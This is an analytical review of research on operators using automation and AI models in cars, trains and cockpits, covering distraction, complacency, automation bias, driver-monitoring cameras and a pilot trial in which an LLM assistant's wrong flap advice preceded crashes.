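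Average response time rose from 0.89 seconds with the map to 0.99 in the longer AI conversation and 1.03 in the memory task. An extra tenth of a second adds only two metres of travel at 45 mph, but the averages exclude signals that drivers missed, so they understate the effect. Load did not increase as conversations went on, at least for the first 14 exchanges or six minutes.

Drivers' average glances at the screen were far below the two-second limit, but only the short exchange passed the 12-second test for total glance time. Monk and colleagues argue that the total matters less in a conversation, because drivers looked back at the road for more than six seconds between glances, which earlier research found long enough to rebuild their awareness of it. They did so in the longer conversation, but in the short exchange they looked back for only 3.9 seconds. Drivers spent about 16% of each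 short exchange looking at the screen, compared with 5.5% of the time with the map alone. This may be partly because they had to tap the screen twice to start talking, which a button on the steering wheel could avoid.

### Whether the results support safe deployment

According to the paper's abstract, the findings support the safe deployment of such assistants. Google funded the work, helped conceive it and helped decide to submit it for publication, and two of the five authors worked there. Google's involvement is a reason to check the interpretation, though the paper reports its unfavourable numbers openly.

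The conditions were mild. Drivers chose their own topics or picked from suggestions, and nobody had to act on an answer. When a student driver stopped abruptly ahead of one participant, the experimenter paused the task until the participant was comfortable. The team could also replace trials in unusually challenging traffic with practice drives. These precautions were reasonable on a public road, but they removed the moments when a conversation was most likely to matter.

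The high miss rate with the map alone is also hard to interpret. Those drivers took longer to respond (0.89 seconds) than Strayer's drivers did immediately after a voice task (0.81). The comparison is rough because the equipment differed: these drivers responded to a buzzer and Strayer's to lights. But Stojmenova and Sodnik report that people normally respond faster to vibrations than to lights. The buzzer may have been hard to feel through clothing in a moving car, or following a silent map on a set route may already have been demanding. If the map was demanding, a comparison with ordinary driving would have shown a larger impairment from talking. The study included no drive without a map, so it can't separate these explanations.

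Drivers did not seem to notice the load. Their median rating for the mental effort of using Gemini Live was 1 out of 5, the same as for following the map, even though they missed about 50% more signals while using it. Monk and colleagues read the ratings as broadly agreeing with the measurements. The memory task was the hardest by both, but a driver who relied on how demanding the conversation felt would have had little reason to end it.

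The study gives good evidence that talking to Gemini Live on quiet roads puts about as much mental load on a driver as a phone call. To judge whether that load is safe, we also need to know whether phone calls are safe while driving.

### Slower reactions without more crashes

Experiments and crash data give different results for hands-free calls. A 2018 review by Caird and colleagues, which Monk and colleagues cite, combined laboratory, simulator and road experiments. It found that people were moderately slower to react to hazards while talking and noticed fewer targets at the edge of their vision. The effects were similar whether they spoke by phone or to a passenger. *Talking on the Phone While Driving*, a review of simulator studies, also concludes that phone conversations are mentally demanding.

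But Monk and colleagues cite several naturalistic studies, including some of commercial trucks, that found no higher risk of a crash or near-crash during phone conversations. Gregory Fitch, one of the Google authors, led one of them. Recordings of everyday driving better show what happens on real roads because they include everything drivers do to protect themselves, while the experiments better isolate how talking affects a driver's reactions.

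The usual way to reconcile the two is to suppose that drivers compensate by leaving a bigger gap, slowing down, or stopping talking when the road gets difficult. *Mobile Phone Use in a Car-Following Situation*, a simulator study of spoken and handheld texting, found that drivers sensed a greater risk of an accident and compensated while following another car. Drivers may also save their calls for easy stretches of road, which would partly explain why calls look safe. Talking may also keep some tired drivers awake, which would offset part of the harm.

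### When the driver cannot slow down or stop talking

Drivers can compensate only when they are free to change something. In the neutral-section incident described earlier, slowing down would have caused the stop the driver was trying to avoid. A pilot on final approach can't slow down much either. Both can break off a conversation, but then they lose advice that is useful only before the deadline. A truck driver with a warning light can often pull over, so the naturalistic evidence applies best on the road.

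Car drivers can avoid talking in difficult traffic, but an operator facing a fault has to ask about it while controlling a vehicle in an abnormal state. The operator may have minutes to spare, as with a minor fault on an open line, and could wait for a quiet stretch before asking.

Discussing a fault with an assistant is also harder than chatting about sports, where losing track has no consequences. An operator who hears "keep traction demand below 70%" has to remember the number, compare the advice with what they know, and decide whether to follow it. Pashler's bottleneck restricts choosing actions and retrieving memories, and the memory task in the Gemini study also made drivers hold words in mind while working something out. Spoken fault advice may therefore load an operator more than the 43% miss rate for casual conversation suggests. This is an inference, since none of these driving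 studies tested people who had to act on an LLM's advice about a fault.

### ChatGPT in a driving simulator

In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) found that people drove more steadily with an LLM to talk to. Forty drivers with an average age of 24 used a simulator that moved with the simulated car. Each drove for about 15 minutes with no assistant, with an assistant that only spoke scripted lines, and with a ChatGPT-based assistant that could hold a conversation. Every drive included four unpleasant events, such as a child running into the road or a car cutting in. After each event, a hidden experimenter triggered the same sympathetic remarks from both assistants.

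| Variation during the drive (standard deviation) | No assistant | Scripted assistant | ChatGPT assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up and slowing down | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Position in the lane | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The ChatGPT assistant did significantly better than both alternatives on all three measures. But steady driving is weak evidence that drivers reacted in time, and the experiment didn't test reaction time. Stojmenova and Sodnik cite research on a lane-changing test suggesting that cognitive distraction affects whether drivers detect and respond to signs, while drifting in the lane results more from looking away. A driver deep in conversation could therefore hold the lane well and still brake late.

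Talking was also optional, and a few participants never spoke to the assistant. The others could wait for easy moments to talk, which a deadline would prevent. The drivers went straight ahead for the whole session, so many of those moments were probably dull, and a conversation may have given them something to do.

Drivers asked the assistant for advice, including whether to overtake and whether to go around people in the road. About a quarter of the 251 remarks and requests that the researchers sorted by topic concerned the drive itself. The assistant had no view of the simulated road, and it did not adequately handle about 35% of all requests because of missing information, misheard speech, delays and lost connections. Even so, its friendly conversation evidently appealed to drivers, and 25 of 39 liked it best. Drivers also reported more emotional trust in it than in the scripted assistant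 (3.77 against 2.63), but their confidence in its competence and reliability was not significantly higher on the trust questionnaire.

### Does the style of conversation matter?

Research on conversational style has mostly measured what drivers like. Bond and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers preferred empathic speech to coloured lighting as a response to their mood, and one in which they had fewer accidents when the voice matched their emotions. They also cite work showing that some drivers prefer brief commands to conversation, which takes longer because the speakers take turns. These results offer little guidance on how an advisory should sound, because cheering up an annoyed motorist is different from explaining a traction fault.

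A more relevant difference is whether the other speaker knows what is happening on the road. Bond's team describes a simulator study by Drews and colleagues in which drivers made fewer errors when talking to a passenger than on a hands-free phone. The passengers paused or changed the subject when driving became difficult. Caird's review found no such advantage on average, so passengers may not reliably adjust in this way. An assistant that receives only the driver's voice can't do so at all. In the Gemini study, the experimenter had to pause the conversation.

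### Talking to stay awake

Too little load can also be dangerous. People who only supervise an automated vehicle become bored and sleepy, and may then be slow to take over. According to one theory, attention shrinks when a task demands little of it, so a light conversation could restore some.

Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, studied conversation with an assistant on a test track, with 40 people in a car that drove itself but could prompt them to take over. After about half an hour of varied driving, the car drove the same dull circuit seven times. Near the end, a GPT-4 assistant called Zoe talked to 25 participants for two minutes about what they could see. The other 15 had no conversation.

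Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 at three points in the session. Ratings fell significantly in the group that talked with the assistant, Zoe, but not in the group that didn't. The two groups differed significantly only at the last rating, after the conversation (p = 0.028). But people who have just talked to an assistant can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and the last rating came only about a minute after Zoe stopped. The paper does not establish how long the effect lasts or report whether Zoe's group took over the car any better.

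Earlier work gives some reason to think a voice agent might help drivers stay alert. Cockram and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a voice agent played recorded messages every three minutes during a half-hour automated drive. Participants were less sleepy and had no microsleeps, and a follow-up found they were 39% more likely to take over successfully.

A newer simulator experiment with 28 people (Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues, 2026, in *ELI*) compared ordinary takeover requests with an LLM assistant that discussed manoeuvres with the driver. With the assistant, drivers stayed more engaged, left the lane less often and kept larger safety margins. The assistant also explained the traffic situation and let drivers accept or reject a manoeuvre, so the benefit may have come from the information or the shared control as much as from the talking.

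These results matter most for operators who mainly monitor, such as a train driver who watches the line while the train accelerates and brakes by itself. They don't apply when something goes wrong, because an operator dealing with a fault already has plenty to think about. Even on the empty test track, the people who had not become sleepy were the most likely to complain that Zoe would be a distraction.

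## Why operators stop checking reliable automation

An alert, undistracted operator can still miss an automation error because they have stopped looking for one. Automation complacency means checking automation too little because it usually works. An operator who rarely checks is complacent only if more checks would have been worth the effort. A conscientious person can be complacent in this sense without noticing, even though the word suggests smugness in everyday speech.

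Checking a machine that is working properly takes effort and finds no faults. Other tasks, such as answering a controller on the radio, have an immediate benefit, so the operator gradually gives them more attention. If the machine fails only once in several months, little happens to reverse this. When it does fail, the operator is less likely to be looking and has had little practice at recognising a failure.

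### The first experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

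After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using the one with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference which routine they used. So people could recognise failures, but missed more of them when they also had to manage tracking and fuel.

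The experiment mainly compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so the result doesn't simply mean that people pay less attention to better automation. People may watch a machine less closely when its reliability stays the same, perhaps because a change in performance reminds them that it can fail. The effect took 20 minutes to appear in the laboratory, while a driver may use the same equipment for years.

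In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. This makes sense if most practice is with automation that works. They gave attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information themselves and can end up following wrong advice.

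### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule shows when an operator should check a piece of advice. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that the operator avoids by finding it, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the operator pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking is therefore the better choice when

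p × d × L > c

Suppose wrong advice about a fault delays a train by an hour, or 3,600 seconds. A driver who spends 20 seconds checking the advice catches half of all errors. Checking saves time on average if p, the probability that the advice is wrong, is above 20 ÷ (0.5 × 3,600), which is 1.1%, or one wrong answer in 90.

The driver does not know p and has to estimate it from experience. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to do this for someone who starts with no idea how good the assistant is. After n correct answers and no wrong ones, the estimated chance that the next answer is wrong is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

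| Correct answers in a row | Estimated chance that the next is wrong | Expected delay that a check avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 900 s |
| 8 | 10% | 180 s |
| 48 | 2% | 36 s |
| 88 | 1.1% | 20 s |
| 198 | 0.5% | 9 s |

Nobody does this calculation in a cab, but people come to expect what they have seen before. After 89 correct answers, this driver is slightly better off not checking, and stopping is a reasonable response to the record.

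The record may still mislead the driver. An assistant that is wrong 3.3% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of giving 89 correct answers in a row. Checking its next answer would save 59 seconds on average, three times as long as the check takes. A driver who skips checks will also count a wrong answer as correct if it does no visible harm, so the driver's estimate of the error rate can keep falling even if the assistant gets no better.

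Under this rule, the operators who know least about the equipment, and so are least able to judge the advice, stop checking it soonest. If a driver's check finds only one error in ten, checking is worthwhile only while p is above 5.6%, and the driver has reason to stop after 17 correct answers.

If a mistake could cause a collision, L is so large that even a very small p justifies a check. But checking also takes the driver's attention from the line, which raises c, and it may take more time than the driver has. The driver also bears most of the burden of checking, while passengers and the railway bear most of the loss.

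### Whether sparse checking is a mistake

The human factors researcher Neville Moray objected to the idea of complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000) wrote that the term blames operators for failing to detect signals when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Under the rule, an operator should check only occasionally if p is low and c is high, and will sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than was worthwhile.

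*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a model to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then measured how far people in earlier experiments had departed from it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a worse strategy, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it worse.

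Defenders of the idea can reply that everyone in the 1993 experiment had the same tasks and the same time, yet those with the changing routine caught more failures. The others could presumably have caught more too. Moray's objection is strongest on blame. Even if drivers divide their attention sensibly, a railway may still have a problem when the automation fails. It can reduce that problem by making checks quicker or better at finding errors.

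Something similar happens without automation. Aerossurance describes a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster in England, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again. The team later agreed that complacency was a factor. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance also discusses, recommends replacing the term "complacency" with "risk perception" and "risk tolerance". A driver with poor risk perception has misjudged p and needs better information about the assistant. A driver with high risk tolerance knows p but skips the check anyway, so making the check quicker might help more.

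### Where drivers look when automation helps

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) looked for complacency among professional train drivers using PZB, the German train protection system. *Automated Detection of Train Drivers' Head Movements* (Schackmann and Bosch, 2024) describes how the system works. Magnets beside the rails pass information about speed limits and hazards to equipment on the train, which warns the driver and applies the emergency brakes if the driver does not respond in time. The driver still has to watch for and obey trackside signals.

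Naumann, Wörle and Dietsch, in *The effect of train protection systems on train drivers' visual attention*, tracked the eyes of 20 experienced drivers as they followed a timetable on a 30-minute simulated run, once with PZB and once without. The order varied between drivers. With PZB, the drivers started braking later, looked more at the display and less at the track, and cross-checked less between the track, the display and the timetable.

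The drop in cross-checking is the best evidence of complacency here, because comparing sources is how a driver would notice that one of them was wrong. Later braking is harder to interpret. A driver with no protection system has good reason to leave a larger margin. Schackmann and Bosch's drivers also rated their familiarity with PZB at 9.76 out of 10, so they may have been especially careful because driving without it was unusual for them. The experiment also included no equipment failure for the drivers to miss.

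Drivers using the European Train Control System (ETCS), the newer system in Schackmann and Bosch's study, have to look at the cab display because the information that matters for driving appears mainly there. With PZB, the signals are outside the cab, and drivers who watch the display may see them later.

Cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises raise the same concern. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and findings conflicted on whether mental workload differed from ordinary driving. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), suggests one reason for the variation. Drivers who did something unrelated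 to driving were less aware of the situation with automation than when they drove by hand. This resembles the 1993 result, in which people missed more failures only when they had other tasks. The effect of automation on safety depends partly on what drivers do with the attention it frees.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works. It also makes performance worse when the automation fails, because the operator has to take over a task that they have not been following closely. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", by analogy with tall trees, which fall farther.

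A meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry the action out. The meta-analysis ranked a system higher if it took over later stages or did more at a given stage, then correlated the ranks with performance using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Routine performance tended to be better with higher-ranked systems, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. In the nine experiments where people also had to do the task by hand after the automation broke down, their performance tended to be worse with higher-ranked systems, with an average correlation of −0.34.

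The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. The averages were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but the second average appears to come from only two of the experiments, so it is weak evidence for a sharp boundary.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. They listed those four alongside their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. In the table, a positive number means more automation went with better results, and 0 means no clear relation. Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next.

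| Participants | Routine work | Manual work after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own field | −0.82 | no result | 0 |
| Military personnel, on a futuristic task | 0 | no result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | no result | no result |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | no result | 1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence of the effect in complex work. Their table also provides little evidence against it, because it gives results for manual work after a breakdown only for the air traffic controllers. They then tested the predictions with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) they reported no trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the degree of automation had made no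 difference in that experiment, but argued that it did not properly test what happens when automation fails.

"More automation" may also not be a single quantity. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had taught pilots a fixed ranking of automation levels. Several dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that do not fit a ranking. Laboratory studies of students give the trade-off reasonable support, but it is unsettled whether it applies to professionals. A designer who assumes that it does not is relying on very few tests.

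### Using cameras to monitor the driver

A camera could sound an alert when operators look away too much. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether the equipment can detect this behavior in a train cab. The US Federal Railroad Administration sponsored the work, which ran from 2022 to 2024.

Nine passenger train drivers drove a full-sized simulator at night from Delaware to New Jersey and back. Each direction took about two hours at 80 mph (129 km/h), with no stops. The researchers designed the run to be dull, and many drivers said afterwards that they struggled to stay alert. A SmartEye camera above the controls recorded each driver, and five also wore ETVision eye-tracking glasses.

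The camera tracked head position well for at least 85% of every trip. It tracked the pupils badly for more than half of every driver's session, so its estimates of where drivers were looking were poor. Its longest spell of poor head tracking lasted 267 seconds, during which a train at 80 mph covers more than nine kilometres. The glasses lost both of one driver's pupils for nearly five minutes. They also recorded another driver's eyes as closed for over three minutes, but the video showed this was wrong.

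According to the camera, the drivers looked away from the track for more than ten seconds on 64 occasions. The five drivers with glasses accounted for 58 of these. Those five may have been more bored than the other four, but Dunn and colleagues think the glasses and the camera interfered with each other, so many of the 64 are probably errors. If an alert had sounded each time, drivers would have had good reason to ignore it.

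The drivers also stood up and moved around the cab, which tired drivers do to stay awake, and this takes the face out of a single fixed camera's view. Several cameras might solve this but would cost more. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for real cabs. They tested only detection, so it is still unknown whether an alert would get a bored driver to watch the line properly again.

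Head tracking is cheaper than eye tracking and works better for drivers who wear ordinary glasses. Schackmann and Bosch tried it with 25 drivers but got usable data from only 20 because of recording faults and other problems. Earlier eye-tracking research had found that drivers look inside the cab more with ETCS than with PZB. The head tracker showed no significant difference between the two systems in how far drivers tilted their heads up or down. Drivers may have lowered their eyes to the screen without lowering their heads, in which case head tracking would miss much of the reading that an advisory requires.

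Even a perfect eye tracker could not measure whether an operator had judged the advice. A driver who checks a doubtful answer against the manual looks down for longer than one who accepts it at a glance, so the system would be more likely to alert the careful driver.

### What carries over when the operator still acts

None of these experiments used a language model, and most of the automation in them monitored or acted on its own. When such automation fails, the failure takes effect whether or not anyone is looking. Wrong advice has no effect until the operator acts on it, so the operator has one more chance to notice the mistake, but may still miss it, particularly if they habitually acknowledge messages without reading them.

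The 1993 experiment quite closely resembles using an AI assistant to monitor a train's equipment and report faults. A driver with other things to do may treat the assistant's silence as proof that nothing is wrong. A driver who asks about a known fault is already paying attention to it, so the main danger is instead that they accept the answer too readily.

A single answer can also include both analysis and instruction, which fall on opposite sides of the boundary in the meta-analysis. "Traction converter 2 has shut down after a cooling fault" analyses the situation and leaves the driver to work out what to do. "Do not reset the converter while the train is moving" tells the driver what to do. Drivers who always receive the instruction may lose practice at working out the response, even though they still carry it out themselves. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive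 recovery under automation*, handing automated tasks back to the operator at intervals can prevent complacency. The equivalent for advisories would be to have drivers diagnose some faults without help, preferably in a simulator.

An LLM can be much more reliable on some questions than on others, even though its answers all sound the same. Suppose IDAS-LLM finds no suitable passage in the manuals for one question in 20 and answers from its training alone. If 10% of those answers are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the answers based on a manual, then just under 1% of all answers are wrong. In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile below 1.1%, so a driver who cannot tell the answers apart has reason to stop checking altogether. Yet checking an answer with no manual behind it would still take only 20 seconds and prevent 180 seconds of expected delay. IDAS-LLM names the document it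 used when it has one, but a busy driver can easily overlook a missing name. Clearly marking the unsupported answers would let the driver check only those.

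## Why operators follow wrong advice, and what cockpit trials found

People often follow advice even when an instrument in plain view contradicts it. Researchers have studied this in flight simulators since the early 1990s, mostly with older automation. Trials of language models in cockpits are recent and small, but one recorded crashes after pilots received a wrong answer.

### Omission and commission errors

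Automation bias, in which an automated cue replaces the operator's own search for information, can lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. The missed failures in the complacency experiments were omission errors, but an operator who asks an assistant about a known fault is more exposed to commission errors.

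*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds of error with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on which button to press. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

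| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one.

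Even so, the aid raised the overall score. A student who always obeyed it would have got 88 events right, more than the average without it and almost the same as the average with it. Obeying the aid was therefore a sensible way to save effort in an experiment that counted every event equally, but it might not be in a real aircraft.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, believing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been describing what they had already done.

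In a second experiment, 144 students did the same kind of task alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error, although the partner also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, students followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, but adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not.

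### Pilots and the false engine fire

Professional pilots follow wrong advice too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

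Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a later trial in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the engine display showed a false fire message, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

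The pilots' reaction is somewhat defensible, because a real engine fire can destroy an aircraft, while a 747 can fly on three engines. Ignoring a true warning could therefore do much more harm than obeying a false one. But the pilots themselves did not take this view when they had time to think. They knew the rule and didn't apply it, which suggests that more instruction in the rule would not have helped much.

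In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An operator may therefore sincerely report having checked an advisory when they did not. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this evidence is weaker because it comes only from an analysis done after the experiment. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier's team found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

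Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the automation anyway. A quicker way to check might help the first group but not the second. The researchers cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators had seen that some displays were incorrect but still acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats.

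On the philosophers' account, operators show automation bias only if they had evidence they could have used. A driver alone with an unfamiliar fault code may have no instrument that contradicts a wrong answer, or no time to look at it. If the driver follows the answer, the philosophers would not call this bias, but the danger to the train is the same. In the laboratory, the correct answer was always on the screen or a few indicators away, so those experiments may understate how often operators would follow wrong advice about a fault.

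Some people also make the opposite mistake and reject a system's advice after seeing it err, even when it performs better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

### What time pressure does to reliance

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) define appropriate reliance as taking correct advice and disregarding incorrect advice. An operator can therefore fail by rejecting correct advice or by following incorrect advice.

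| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Appropriate | Commission error |
| Operator rejects it | Good advice wasted | Appropriate |

A study that measures only how closely people follow advice can't show whether their reliance is appropriate. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 specialists, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The specialists first worked alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an estimate from an image-recognition model, not a language model. For half of the images, they had a ten-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

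The researchers calculated reliance as

distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance left to the AI's estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so reliance is 0.5. A score of 0 means the pathologist kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's.

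Mean reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005). This modest increase covers good and bad advice together. The formula also counts movement away from the advice as reliance, so a pathologist who moved from 30% to 20%, away from the AI's 50%, would still score 0.25. People in a hurry probably give less consistent estimates, which would raise the score even if they ignored the AI. The result is some evidence that time pressure makes experts rely more on advice, but it doesn't establish that they follow more wrong advice.

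Rosbach and colleagues also found that specialists gave the AI more weight when its wrong estimate was close to their own wrong estimate. They call this false confirmation. The effect was slightly weaker with the timer, although they had expected it to be stronger.

Haduong and Smith did separate good advice from bad. They paid 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For a third of the reviews, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some workers saw only the verdict, some saw it with the words that influenced it highlighted, and some saw it with an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could justify either verdict on the same review.

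The researchers then calculated two shares:

- of the cases where the worker was wrong at first and the AI was right, how many the worker corrected
- of the cases where the worker was right at first and the AI was wrong, how many the worker left alone

With ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit significantly reduced both shares (p < 0.01 for each). Workers took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it, so they rushed even though they had time left. A statistical model covering all the groups combined time pressure with the threat of losing money, and found a clear effect of this combined pressure only on the second share.

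Haduong and Smith attribute the result to workers relying more on the AI when they were in a hurry. That would account for the fall in the second share, but it should have raised the first. A better explanation for both is that the workers became worse at telling good advice from bad. The workers were untrained and were not controlling anything, and human judgement on the task is little better than chance. The result is still a reason to be careful with fluent explanations in a cab, because the group given ChatGPT's explanations had the best overall accuracy but showed the largest drop in appropriate reliance under the time limit.

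### Twenty-three pilots at Telluride

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on language models in a cockpit, from a simulator trial with 23 pilots. The team, from MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs, recreated conditions from real accidents in mountainous terrain and compared two assistants.

Eleven pilots had a chat assistant that used Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and retrieved information from the aircraft's manuals, runway and airspace documents, and instructional flying videos. They could type or speak their questions. The researchers encouraged them to use the assistant but did not require it.

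The other pilots had LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), which is unrelated to the locomotive assistant of the same name. LISA read the simulated aircraft's instruments and used rules and machine learning to compare the situation with past accidents and near-accidents. It gave short spoken and written alerts without being asked. On one flight, it warned the pilot about the runway, reminded them to set the propeller and flaps, and gave a climb speed.

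Every pilot flew a fully loaded Beech G36, a small single-engine aircraft, from the airport at Telluride, Colorado. The simulated temperature was 39°C. Hot air at a high airport is thin, so the aircraft would perform as if at about 14,000 feet, with hardly any power to spare.

In the first scenario, the engine was partly failing. The only sign was that the tachometer showed 2,500 revolutions per minute on take-off instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed only if they rejected the take-off.

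In the second scenario, the engine was sound and the aircraft stood at the start of runway 09. The wind favoured this runway, but the runway slopes uphill towards a canyon, so taking off in the other direction was safer. The flaps also had to be up, which pilots could find out from the 419-page handbook. Many pilots would expect otherwise, because most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended. Pilots had up to two attempts and passed if they reached 14,500 feet.

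| Pilots who passed | Chat assistant | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario: rejected the take-off | 0% | 80% |
| Second scenario: cleared the mountains | 36% | 100% |

The figures exclude anyone who refused to fly. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pilots.

### What the chat assistant did and did not cause

Arnold and colleagues attribute two crashes directly to the chat assistant, both in the second scenario. Only two of the 11 pilots used it there, and they asked about the flap setting for take-off. According to the team's paraphrase, the assistant recommended slightly extended flaps, the usual choice for a training aircraft, when the correct setting for this aircraft in those conditions was up. The assistant hallucinated even though its retrieval system contained the manuals. The wrong setting reduced the aircraft's performance, and the pilots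 lost control and hit the ground.

The answer agreed with what most pilots already believed, and Arnold and colleagues write that it removed a pilot's doubts. A pilot who had been about to open the handbook no longer had a reason to. The pathologists showed the same false confirmation.

It is harder to show that the pilots would otherwise have survived. Seven of the 11 pilots in the chat group failed the second scenario, so if both users were among them, five of the nine who ignored the assistant failed too. If the advice had made no difference, the chance that both users would be among the seven failures would be (7 ÷ 11) × (6 ÷ 10), or 38%. The numbers therefore add little to the case for blaming the assistant, which rests on its wrong and dangerous answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Arnold and colleagues make the weaker claim that the information "contributed to" the loss of control.

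In the first scenario, all 11 pilots in the chat group took off with a failing engine and crashed, but the researchers do not attribute any of these crashes to wrong advice. The pilots did not recognise the low engine speed, so they had no reason to ask about it. The assistant did not help these pilots, or those who crashed in the second scenario without using it, but it did not cause their crashes.

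No group flew without an assistant, so the trial cannot show whether pilots did worse with the chat assistant than they would have with none. The researchers wanted to keep pilots from knowing which system was new, and pilots without an assistant would have known at once that they didn't have it. The nearest substitute is the nine pilots who ignored the assistant, about four of whom passed. But they are not a fair comparison group, because they chose not to use it after a bad experience in the first scenario.

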